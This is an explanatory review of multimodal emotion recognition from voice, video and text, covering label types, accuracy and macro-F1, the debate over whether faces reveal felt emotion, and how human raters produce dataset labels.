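# Multimodal emotion recognition from voice, video and text, and its reliability

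## What an emotion recognition system takes in and gives out

An emotion recognition system is a computer program that estimates a person's emotion, usually from video of the face, the sound of the voice and the words the person uses. Each of these inputs is a channel, or modality, and a multimodal system combines several. Some systems also use heart rate or skin conductance, but measuring these requires sensors on the body, so most work uses only face, voice and text. Developers intend the technology for healthcare, education, marketing and, increasingly, AI assistants that people talk to.

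The field dates from the mid-1990s. In *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the MIT Media Laboratory, Picard argued that computers could infer emotion from measurable signs such as facial movement and tone of voice. She imagined a computer piano teacher that slows down when it detects a frustrated pupil. In a book of the same title, Picard (1997) defined the subject as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions".

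### One remark, three channels

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant on a tablet to book a train for Friday. The assistant books Thursday and reads out the confirmation. The user says "great, that's just perfect" in a flat voice, with a tight smile.

Software finds the face in each video frame and encodes its shape and movement. In a tight smile, for example, the corners of the mouth rise slightly, the lips stay pressed together and the area around the eyes barely moves. A classifier trained on broad, posed smiles may label this as weak happiness because the corners of the mouth rise in both. Poor light or a hand over the mouth can hide these cues completely.

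The microphone supplies a waveform, from which software can recover the prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality of the speech. The user's pitch hardly moves, which could reflect sarcasm, tiredness or the way that person always talks. No single tone of voice marks sarcasm. According to the research that *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) reviews, a primary cue is a mismatch between the remark and its context, and prosody then shifts the interpretation. Here the context is the wrong train, and a system that processes one utterance at a time lacks that information.

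Speech recognition software supplies the transcript, four words long, two of them strongly positive. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated how much goes missing at this step. Their measure is mutual information,

$$MI(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about some feature of an utterance (whether it is sarcastic, say) and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once channel $X$ is known. They trained one classifier on audio and another on text, and took each classifier's average prediction loss as the estimate of the remaining uncertainty. For sarcasm in television comedies and for emotion in podcasts, the audio carried more than ten times as much information as the text alone. For whether a sentence was a question, the ratio was only 2.4. A weak classifier understates the information in its channel,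 so these ratios are estimates and not constants of English. They also hold for single sentences, and a longer transcript that included the booking error might narrow the gap.

Many assistants nevertheless keep only the transcript. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) distinguishes "cascaded" assistants, which convert speech to text and pass the text to a language model, from "voice-native" ones, which take in the sound directly. In a cascaded assistant, the language model receives only the words of the user's remark, which read as praise.

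Whatever the inputs, the usual output is a probability for each emotion on a list. UEmo-D1, a recent model that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UEmo-D1*, trained on nearly a million examples, works this way. It takes any mix of images, sound and text, together with a list of candidate answers, and computes a score $z$ for each candidate. Leaving aside a constant that adjusts the confidence, the scores become probabilities through the softmax formula:

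$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

If the candidates are happy, neutral, angry and sad, and the remark about the train gets scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.1 (invented for illustration), the formula gives happy 49%, neutral 29%, angry 15% and sad 7%. The probabilities always sum to one across the listed emotions. Whoever wrote this list left out "frustrated", so the system can't assign it any probability, however strong the evidence.

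If "happy" scores highest, the assistant might thank the user, close the task and record a satisfied customer. If "angry" scores highest, it might apologise and check the booking, or offer to connect the user to a human agent. Its designers might also have set a threshold of, say, 60%. A score of 49% would then trigger neither response, and the user would have to repeat the complaint more explicitly.

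### Named categories and numerical scales

The labels happy, neutral, angry and sad describe emotion by category. The best-known set of categories is the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Robert Plutchik proposed eight, in opposed pairs such as joy and sadness, which combine into more complex states. Luo, Yang and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Review in Unimodal and Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2026), note that most public datasets use categories because raters find them intuitive and users can interpret the result. Categories are poor at describing gradual change and mixed feelings, such as those of the user with the wrong ticket, who may be irritated, resigned and faintly amused at once.

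The alternative is to place the emotion on numerical scales. Valence measures how pleasant the state is, arousal (also called activation) how energised the person is, and dominance how much in control they feel. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, but they differ in dominance. On scales from 0 to 1, a valence of 0.3 and an arousal of 0.35 would put the user on the unpleasant, low-energy side without forcing a choice between annoyance and disappointment. However, people don't usually think of their moods as numbers, and a designer still has to decide at what value the assistant should apologise.

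The two kinds of output can differ on the same sound. Luo, Lu and Salam had a speech synthesiser read the same scripts in a neutral voice and a frustrated one, and ran a recogniser of each kind on 706 matched pairs. On the scales, mean arousal rose from 0.512 to 0.548, and it was higher in the frustrated version of 76% of pairs. In the categorical recogniser, the mean probability of anger rose only from 0.024 to 0.043, and neutral remained the top label for 82% of the frustrated clips. So a scale can register a shift that is too small to change a label. But the rise in arousal doesn't by itself indicate frustration, because arousal also rises with enthusiasm, and valence, the scale that should separate the two, barely changed (0.494 to 0.499). The frustrated voice was also irritated and intense, whereas frustration expressed in a flat "great, that's just perfect" would probably lower arousal.

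### Felt, displayed and perceived emotion

The probability that a system assigns to "happy" can mean at least three different things, and much confusion about these systems comes from mixing them up.

Felt emotion is what the person experiences. The user in this clip feels irritated, but usually the only way to find that out is to ask. Displayed emotion is what the person shows, deliberately or not, which here includes the smile, the flat voice and the positive words. Perceived emotion is what observers judge the person to be expressing, and three observers of this clip might well answer "annoyed", "neutral" and "happy". Picard drew most of this distinction in the 1995 report, which separates a person's emotional state, which nobody else can observe directly, from the expression that helps others guess at it. Picard used "recognizing emotions" to mean measuring behaviour that probably corresponds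 to an underlying emotion.

Each target needs its own kind of label, the answer that a dataset treats as correct. For felt emotion, researchers collect self-reports. Displayed emotion is harder to label, because once an observer names it, the result is a perception. Researchers therefore use the intended emotion instead. With actors, they record which emotion they asked for. With written posts, they can ask the writer. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) did this for 7,200 social media posts, collecting the emotion that the event had caused separately from the emotion that the writer put into the post. Perceived emotion needs only outside raters, whom researchers can hire online in large numbers.

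An emotion classifier's score depends on which label it is trained to predict, even when the recordings are the same. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) used 6,902 clips of Italian speakers acting seven emotions, each judged by five listeners. They trained the same kinds of small classifier twice, once to predict the emotion the speaker was asked to act and once to predict the listeners' most frequent answer. Averaged across categories, the best classifier for the acted emotion correctly identified 82.5% of clips, compared with 74.6% for the best classifier for the listeners' answer. Neither score measures how well a classifier recognizes what the speakers felt while acting. Giordano and colleagues warn against reading the gap between the scores as a difference in ability, since the classifiers were predicting different labels.

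Most systems learn the third target, perceived emotion. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost observe in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) that large speech collections typically carry only observers' labels, and Bagdon and colleagues report that outside readers are the most common source of labels for text. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes the traditional method for speech, which is to take the majority or plurality vote of a group of raters and train on that single answer. "Happy, 49%" therefore means roughly that raters similar to those who labelled the training data would more likely call this clip happy than anything else on the list. The user's irritation affects this output only to the extent that it shows. People can miss irritation too. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found customer-service messages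 that their writers tagged as annoyed and outside annotators read as neutral.

The term "emotion recognition" also covers tasks other than recognising the emotion a person expresses. Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 75.6% for UEmo-D1 over 41 test sets, but some of those sets concern the emotion a picture is likely to evoke in a viewer, and others concern humour and sarcasm. For someone choosing a model for a voice assistant, the result for speakers in conversation (77.6%) or for voice alone (72.8%) is more relevant than the average.

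### Accuracy, chance level and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the label. It is hard to interpret without a chance level, the score that a system would get with no information about the clip. With three equally common emotions, random guessing gets about 33%. But emotions in real recordings are seldom equally common. If 80 of 100 clips are neutral, a system that always answers "neutral" scores 80% without using anything in the clips, so comparing its score with 33% would be misleading.

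A confusion matrix shows the trick. It has a row for each label and a column for each answer, so every kind of mistake has its own cell. Here is an invented one for a second system, tested on the same 100 clips.

| Label | Answer: neutral | Answer: angry | Answer: happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (80 clips) | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| Angry (12 clips) | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Happy (8 clips) | 2 | 1 | 5 |

This system is right 77 times, so it is less accurate than the system that always answers "neutral", but it finds eight of the twelve angry clips and five of the eight happy ones. The one clip in the angry row and the happy column could be "great, that's just perfect", if the raters recognized the sarcasm and the classifier failed to detect it.

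Macro-F1 puts the two systems in the right order. For each emotion, precision is the share of the system's answers of that kind that are correct, and recall is the share of the clips with that label that the system finds. The F1 score combines them,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. The system in the table gets 0.86 for neutral, 0.55 for angry and 0.45 for happy, a macro-F1 of 0.62. The one that always answers "neutral" gets 0.89, 0 and 0, which averages to 0.30.

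Some models give nearly every clip the same label. In Wu and colleagues' voice tests, a competing model called OneEmo reached 27.5% accuracy but an F1 of only 7.5%, as one would expect from such a model. Luo, Lu and Salam found the same behaviour in eight voice-native models. They used 15-second excerpts, half in a neutral voice and half in a frustrated one, so guessing would give 50%. Ten people labelled 65.3% of the excerpts correctly, while the models scored between 48% and 50% because they called almost everything neutral. On a test set with 80% neutral clips, the same behaviour would have scored close to 80%.

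An average score can also hide large differences between emotions. When individual readers in Bagdon and colleagues' study tried to name the emotion a writer had expressed, their macro-F1 was 0.47, but the F1 for each emotion ranged from 0.35 for surprise to 0.60 for sadness. The off-diagonal cells of a confusion matrix show which emotions are mistaken for which. In the Italian recordings, the listeners' most frequent answer matched the acted emotion for 92% of neutral clips and 67% of fearful ones, and the most common confusion was between fear and sadness.

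### Where error can enter

In the example of the wrong train ticket, errors can arise before any machine is involved. An irritated person may smile out of politeness or habit, so their expression can already mislead. The camera and microphone then lose some of the signal, and a cascaded assistant discards the audio. The raters who labelled the training clips may also have disagreed, and a label chosen by majority vote hides this. The classifier for each channel may have learned signs that hold for actors in a studio but fail for someone in a kitchen.

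The channels also conflict, since the words and the smile point to happiness and the voice does not. Fusion, the step that combines the channels into one estimate, has to resolve this conflict, and *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) cites work in which models largely ignored the sound once they had the text. The stated confidence of 49% may not match how often such answers are right. The assistant may then act on the estimate and make things worse. If its developer later trains it to produce whatever makes users look happy, this clip would make the wrong booking count as a success.

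An assistant's final behaviour does not show which stage of the process failed. If it responds to a frustrated user exactly as it does to a calm one, it may have detected the frustration and sensibly kept to the task, or it may have detected nothing. Luo, Lu and Salam separate these cases by measuring three things on the same clips: whether the frustration is present in the sound, whether the model identifies it when prompted, and whether the model's performance on the task changes.

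## How well faces, voices and words reveal what a person feels

The user with the wrong train ticket felt irritated but smiled. The more often people show something other than what they feel, the less reliable every later step of emotion recognition can be, because no classifier can recover a feeling that left no trace in the face, voice or words.

Psychologists ask two questions about the link between feeling and display. Reliability is how often the feeling produces the display: when people are angry, how often do they scowl? Specificity is how far the display belongs to that feeling alone: do people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating? Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the research on faces with both questions in mind. They point out that an app that labels a scowling user "angry" makes a reverse inference, from the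 display back to the feeling. Bayes' rule gives the chance that this inference is right:

$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{angry})\,P(\text{angry})}{P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{angry})\,P(\text{angry}) + P(\text{scowl} \mid \text{not angry})\,P(\text{not angry})}.$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that people are angry in 10% of moments and scowl in 20% of those. If they also scowl in 5% of all other moments, they are angry in only 31% of the moments when they scowl. If they scowl in just 1% of other moments, the figure rises to 69%. Reliability is equally low in both cases, since an observer who relies on scowls will miss four in five angry moments, but a scowl is better evidence of anger in the second case.

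### The dispute between Ekman and Barrett

In Paul Ekman's basic-emotion theory, each of a small set of emotions evolved with its own typical facial expression, or prototype. For anger, the prototype is a furrowed brow, wide eyes and tightened lips. The expression in a particular episode may include an extra movement or lack a typical one. When an angry person smiles instead, the theory explains the smile by something separate from the emotion, such as deliberate suppression or a display rule (a social norm about which emotions to show and to whom). On this view, an observer who could account for such influences should be able to identify the emotion from the face.

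Psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, as Siegel and colleagues (2018) summarise it, treats a category such as anger as a population of highly variable instances, each fitted to its context. Someone might scowl at a careless driver, smile at an unfair boss and go quiet with a friend, and be angry all three times. In Barrett's view, none of these is the core expression of anger, with the others as distortions of it. An observer who sees the face clearly but doesn't know the situation therefore lacks part of the evidence.

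The two sides are closer than they used to be. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro defend a revised basic-emotion theory, but they accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in voice, gaze, posture and touch. The two sides still disagree about how strong the link between expression and emotion is and why it varies.

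### How often the predicted face appears

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip chosen to provoke an emotion, ask them what they felt, and code their facial movements from video. The best-known coding scheme is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which lists visible movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, without naming any emotion.

Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols have combined the results of such experiments several times. Barrett and colleagues report one version that covered 47 studies and 3,599 people. The predicted face appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 15% to 25% across emotions, and its intensity had a correlation of 0.32 with the measure of emotion. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) then separated complete expressions from partial ones. The complete predicted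 expression accompanied the emotion only 13% of the time, which rose to 23% when they counted partial expressions. The correlation between reported intensity and facial intensity was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

A comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It calculated that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. It also objected to some exclusions, such as leaving studies of "amusement" out of the main analysis of happiness, arguing that they probably lowered the result.

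A correlation of 0.30 between reported feeling and facial intensity is substantial evidence that emotions influence faces. But it is little help to a machine that has to judge one person on one occasion, because differences in reported feeling account for about 9% of the variation in facial intensity (0.30 squared is 0.09). *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025), a review that cites both sides of the debate, describes the relationship as above chance but "weak and variable".

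Specificity is harder to assess because most studies don't report how often a face appears when the emotion is absent, but the existing examples are discouraging. People who aren't happy can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, which raises the lips and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, though many researchers have regarded it as the sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, and their smiling depended more on whether they were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were.

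In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 148 Korean adults watch video clips alone on a laptop while a webcam recorded their faces. Commercial software, rather than human coders, scored their expressions. For joyful clips, the correlation between reported joy and the software's score for a happy face was 0.43. For frightening clips the equivalent correlation was 0.28, and for sad clips it was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero. The sad clips did make people sad, with a median rating of 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 9, but the median score for negative expression was 0.18, barely above the 0.17 for neutral clips.

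The link between feeling and expression looks stronger when researchers compare people with themselves. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* followed players through competitive tennis matches and found within-person correlations between felt and expressed intensity of 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. Comparisons between people also reflect differences in how expressive each person is, which within-person comparisons remove. A system that had learned how one user expresses emotion might be more accurate for the same reason. Tennis is a favourable case, though, because the emotions are strong and the score indicates whether they are pleasant.

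Posed faces make the link between expression and emotion look stronger than it is. They match the prototypical expression more often than spontaneous faces do, presumably because people pose what they believe the emotion looks like. But even trained performers vary. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors portrayed 13 emotions in response to detailed scenarios, and only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions.

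### The case for richer patterns

Keltner and the psychologist Alan Cowen argue that six prototypes are the wrong thing to look for. In a large test of their alternative, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos of births, funerals, accidents, practical jokes and much else. After each video, the viewers chose from 34 emotion words and rated the strength of each emotion chosen. The English-language version had 1,332 participants and the Japanese version 61. The researchers used a neural network to score every recording for the emotions that human judges would perceive in it, then used a simple linear model to predict the viewers' own reports from those scores. The reports varied along 21 dimensions that the two languages shared, and faces predicted at least 12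 of them.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on averaging. When the model used the mean expression of everyone who had watched a video, its predictions of the mean reported feeling correlated with the real values at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. A single American's reaction captured 14.5% of the variance in the average expression, and a single Japanese viewer's captured 3.1%. The faces of a whole audience therefore give a good idea of what a film is like to watch, but an assistant sees only one person's face. The researchers also told participants to "Use your face expressively", because people in pilot versions had said they were holding back. Without that instruction, participants' faces would probably have revealed less.

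The number of dimensions is open to question too. Cowen and Keltner found the videos by searching for keywords tied to 34 emotions, then asked viewers to choose among the same 34. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) reports the objection that their statistical method favoured finding the categories they started with. The 2024 study reused the videos and the word list with a related method, so the 21 dimensions may partly reflect which emotions were on that list.

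In a companion study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 5,833 people in six countries imitated the expressions in 4,659 photographs and rated what each one conveyed. The study found 28 dimensions of meaning. But these are meanings people attribute to faces, and someone can make a face with a widely understood meaning without feeling that way. Both studies have authors at Hume AI, which develops emotion-sensing software and has a commercial interest in the results.

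### Acted and spontaneous speech

For the voice, the equivalent test compares speakers' ratings of their own emotion with observers' ratings of the same recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues could find only two audio collections with speakers' own ratings on numerical scales. IEMOCAP contains conversations between actors. MuSE contains monologues of about two minutes by people who were not acting. The measure of agreement is the concordance correlation coefficient,

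$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ratings, $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are their means and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ their standard deviations. Identical ratings score 1 and unrelated ones score 0. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC also falls when one set of ratings is consistently higher than the other.

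| Speakers' own ratings against observers' ratings | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Acted conversations (IEMOCAP) | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Unacted monologues (MuSE) | −0.04 | 0.30 |

Observers of the unacted speech could judge to some extent how pleasant the speaker's state was, but not how energised the speaker felt. Acting could explain the gap between the rows, but so could differences in how the speakers rated themselves. The IEMOCAP speakers rated themselves while watching their own recordings, so they had the same evidence as the observers. The MuSE speakers gave one rating straight after each monologue, and El-Tawil and colleagues had to apply it to every 12-second segment.

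Models trained on podcasts labelled by observers had the same weakness. On MuSE, an audio model scored 0.48 at predicting observers' ratings of arousal but only 0.03 at predicting the speakers' own. A text model's score for valence fell from 0.62 to 0.32 when it predicted speakers' ratings instead of observers'. A model can therefore score respectably on the usual test, which is predicting observers' ratings, and still reveal almost nothing about how activated the speaker feels.

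Results were much better when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. A language model graded each monologue from 1 to 5 for personal significance and also estimated its valence. Its valence estimates agreed with the speakers' at 0.8 for grade 5, 0.49 for grade 4, and near zero for grades 1 and 2. Routine requests, such as booking a train, would presumably get low grades. The grades are rough, since the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand, but the pattern makes sense if people are more open about things they care about.

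### Writers and readers

Studies of text compare the writer's emotion labels with the reader's. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who labelled the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 plus neutral. They then recruited six strangers to label each post: three who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these. Five large language models also labelled the posts.

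The language models had a macro-F1 of 0.40 against the writers' labels, compared with 0.32 for the similar strangers and 0.28 for the dissimilar ones. The models scored higher than the similar strangers entirely because of recall. They found 50% of the emotions that writers had marked, while the similar strangers found 29%. Precision was 0.38 for both, so a model that named an emotion was wrong about as often as a similar stranger. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better. Li and colleagues asked the writers which emotions the post expressed, and a writer can express delight about a colleague's promotion without feeling any. Predicting what the writer actually felt could be harder.

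*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* shows that readers can agree with one another about a writer's emotions and still disagree with the writer. Its 179 participants played customers in chats with what most of them believed was a chatbot, although a person was typing the replies. Afterwards, the participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from one conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, outside annotators agreed with one another at 0.61 but with the participants at only 0.21.

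The most striking case is gratitude, on which annotators agreed almost perfectly (0.96), no doubt because messages such as "thank you" are easy to spot. Yet of the messages that either the writer or an annotator labelled as grateful, 56% had the label only from an annotator and 28% had it from both, as people thank a helpdesk out of politeness. For fear, relief and admiration, only the writer reported the emotion in more than 70% of cases. Some of the gap may come from the method, since the annotators had training and the writers had none, and the writers were playing out invented complaints. Even so, high agreement among observers does not guarantee that they are right about the feeling.

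### Display rules, masking and culture

Much of this mismatch is deliberate or habitual. The pilot participants in Cowen and colleagues' study suppressed their reactions even though they were only watching videos at a computer. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, women's faces showed more joy than men's during the joyful clips, but the women didn't rate their joy significantly higher. A system that estimated joy from smiles would have found a difference in feeling that the participants didn't report.

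Cultures differ in how strongly people show emotion. Cowen and colleagues found that many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries, although the reported experiences were similar. They could correct for this because they knew where each viewer came from. A system that applies one threshold everywhere would misjudge people from more reserved cultures more often. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants could copy photographs of all of Ekman's prototypical expressions, but when they responded to emotional scenarios, the expression his theory predicts was the clearest one only for happiness and surprise.

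The same facial movement can also mean different things in different cultures. Barrett and colleagues note that friends in the United States and Europe greet each other by briefly raising their eyebrows, while Samoans use the movement for "yes" and adults in Japan consider it an impolite greeting. The wide-eyed gasp that Ekman's theory assigns to fear looks like anger or a threat to Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea. Two studies from northern Tanzania, reported in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, also found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in the same faces. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured the faces people in remote societies make spontaneously when they feel something. Claims that expressions are universal therefore rest mostly on how people label photographs and on the faces they pose.

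### The limits of self-report

All these comparisons treat the person's own report as the truth, but self-reports are imperfect. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* lists the usual problems: people have to notice the feeling and be willing to report it, and they may give the answer they think the researcher wants or one that makes them look good. Some people have alexithymia, which is difficulty putting feelings into words. Memory also adds error. Choi and colleagues' participants, for example, rated each clip from a screenshot after watching half of the series.

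Noisy reports make the link between feeling and display look weaker than it is. A standard correction in psychology estimates by how much:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y},$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ measure how consistently the self-report and the facial measurement give the same result on repetition. If these were 0.7 and 0.8 (again invented), an observed correlation of 0.30 would imply a true one of 0.40. That is a real improvement, but it does not turn a weak link into a strong one.

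Measuring the body can't settle what a person feels either. Siegel and colleagues combined 202 studies of heart rate, sweating and similar responses to test whether each emotion has its own pattern of bodily responses. According to Barrett and colleagues, who draw on this work, none does, and blood pressure in anger may rise, fall or stay the same. So when an observer and a self-report disagree, no independent measure can show which is right, and studies that report accuracy about felt emotion are measuring agreement with the person's own account.

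### The best any observer could do

Imagine an observer who knows exactly how often each feeling goes with each display, and who always names the likeliest feeling. With $d$ standing for the displays and $f$ for the feelings, this observer's accuracy is

$$A_{\max} = \sum_d P(d)\,\max_f P(f \mid d).$$

Suppose 100 users say "great, that's just perfect" in the same flat voice with the same tight smile, and 60 of them are irritated and 40 are content. A person or machine judging only from the words, voice and face can do no better than to answer "irritated" every time and be wrong about 40 of them.

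Researchers haven't measured these probabilities in everyday life, so the ceiling has no agreed value. But the figures from Durán and Fernández-Dols allow a rough calculation for an observer who relies only on Ekman's prototypes. The assumptions are that the six emotions are equally common, that the predicted face appears in 23% of episodes, and, generously, that it never appears with the wrong emotion. The observer would be right in those 23% and would have to guess among the six emotions in the rest, which would add about 13 percentage points. The total is 36%, compared with 17% for pure guessing.

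Real faces carry more information than the prototypes do. According to *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (2025), human observers typically classify 15% to 65% of spontaneous expressions correctly, and software 50% to 70%. In *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025), ten judges sorted videos of faces into five categories and did no better than chance on fear (19%) and sexual desire (17%), while a classifier beat chance on both. Apparently, a face can contain some evidence of a feeling that people can't use.

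A system trained on observers' labels also learns to reproduce the observers' mistakes. El-Tawil and colleagues found that observers' ratings, averaged over each MuSE monologue, agreed with the speakers' own at 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for arousal. A model that copied the observers perfectly would have got the same scores. The best model in their comparison, which used only the transcript, had already reached 0.35 for valence, so copying the observers more faithfully would not have raised that score. Knowing more about the speaker or the situation might have raised it, and so might asking the speaker.

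## How human raters produce the labels, and how far they agree

The raters whose judgements these models are trained to reproduce are mostly students and paid online workers. They watch or listen to a clip of a few seconds and choose an emotion, often in under a minute. Researchers then combine several raters' answers into the clip's label.

Much of the research on voice, video and text relies on five datasets. The speaker counts for four of them, and their division into acted and spontaneous, come from an overview in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025).

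| Dataset | Material | Speakers | How raters label a clip | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Acted dialogues, scripted and improvised | 10 | Three choose from ten options (majority vote); two rate valence, arousal and dominance | 0.27 |
| MELD | Acted scenes from the sitcom *Friends* | 407 | Three choose from seven options (majority vote) | 0.43 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Spontaneous YouTube monologues | 1,000 | Three rate sentiment and the strength of six emotions (average) | – |
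| CH-SIMS | Mostly acted scenes from Chinese film and television | 474 | Five mark the clip negative, neutral or positive (average) | – |
| MSP-Podcast | Spontaneous podcast speech, sound only | 3,641 identified | Five or more choose from nine options (most votes wins) and rate the three scales (average) | 0.41 |

Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The dashes mark datasets that average numerical ratings. Kappa is a poor fit for these because it counts two close but different ratings as full disagreement.

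### From a recording to a set of votes

MSP-Podcast is the best documented case. Busso's team gathered 6,007 podcasts and used software to cut them into clips of 2.75 to 11 seconds. A shorter clip gives the rater too little to judge, and the emotion may change during a longer one. Most ordinary speech is neutral, so the team ran emotion classifiers over millions of clips and kept those likely to be emotional. As a result, about 30% of the corpus is labelled "neutral", compared with 46% of a test set for which the team skipped this step.

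Each rater hears one clip, chooses a main emotion from eight or writes in another, ticks any secondary emotions, and scores valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7. At first the raters were online workers. In 2021 the team noticed batches in which every clip was labelled "happy", and suspected bots. It eventually threw out 430 workers and their 44,968 answers, and hired students who had passed a screening test. Each week the students saw how their agreement ranked against their colleagues'. Those who fell too low had to re-rate clips on which they had differed from the others, and then saw the others' answers. This feedback probably reduces carelessness, but it also teaches raters to answer alike, so some of the improvement in agreement may be conformity.

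Raters also differ in how much context they get. IEMOCAP's raters watched the video of each conversation in order, so they knew what had come before (*IEMOCAP*, 2008), while MSP-Podcast's raters hear clips in random order. Only an IEMOCAP rater would have known about the wrong train ticket when the user said "great, that's just perfect". *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared the two procedures. Ratings made in context were closer to the speakers' own reports, but out-of-context ratings were easier for a classifier to predict. A developer who chose the procedure with the better classifier scores would therefore have chosen labels further from what speakers said they felt. Some researchers, including Liang, Cheng and colleagues in *Multimodal Fusion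 Interactions* (2023), deliberately limit the evidence and collect separate labels for each channel.

Random order also has a side effect, which Martinez-Lucas and colleagues call affective priming. They compared each rating in MSP-Podcast with the average of the other raters' scores for the same clip. After a run of very high scores, raters tended to score the next clip higher than the others did, and after a run of very low scores, they tended to score it lower. In one example, a rater who had just given valence scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 gave the next clip a 2, while the other four raters gave it 5, 6, 4 and 5. A person who habitually uses one end of the scale would produce the same pattern, so priming may not explain all of it. Such runs are also rare, and only about 4,100 of the 890,851 valence ratings followed one.

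### Merging the votes and dropping clips

The same five raters chose surprise, happy, happy, neutral and happy as the main emotion. MSP-Podcast labels each clip with the option that gets the most votes, so this clip is labelled "happy". Its valence is 4.4, the average of the five raters' scores. If two options tie for first place, the clip goes into a "no agreement" class, which holds 48,180 of the 267,905 clips (18%).

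IEMOCAP uses a similar rule with three raters, who can each tick more than one emotion, and a quarter of its clips have no label. In one improvised scene, a woman about to announce her engagement says "Don't look at my left hand." One rater chose "excited", another chose "happy" and the third ticked both. The two emotions tied at two votes each, so the clip has no label, although the raters barely disagreed.

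Dataset builders handle disagreements among raters in different ways. *MELD* (2018) dropped the few utterances to which all three raters gave different answers, along with the dialogues that contained them. For the dataset in *Emotion and Intent Joint Understanding in Multimodal Conversation* (2024), an additional expert chose the label. *M3ED* (2022), a Chinese dataset, keeps every emotion chosen by at least two raters, so a clip can have several labels. In *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024), a team labelled the disputed podcast clips using a record of how often each rater had agreed with the consensus. If votes are weighted by this record, a rater who is good at noticing unusual emotions has less influence.

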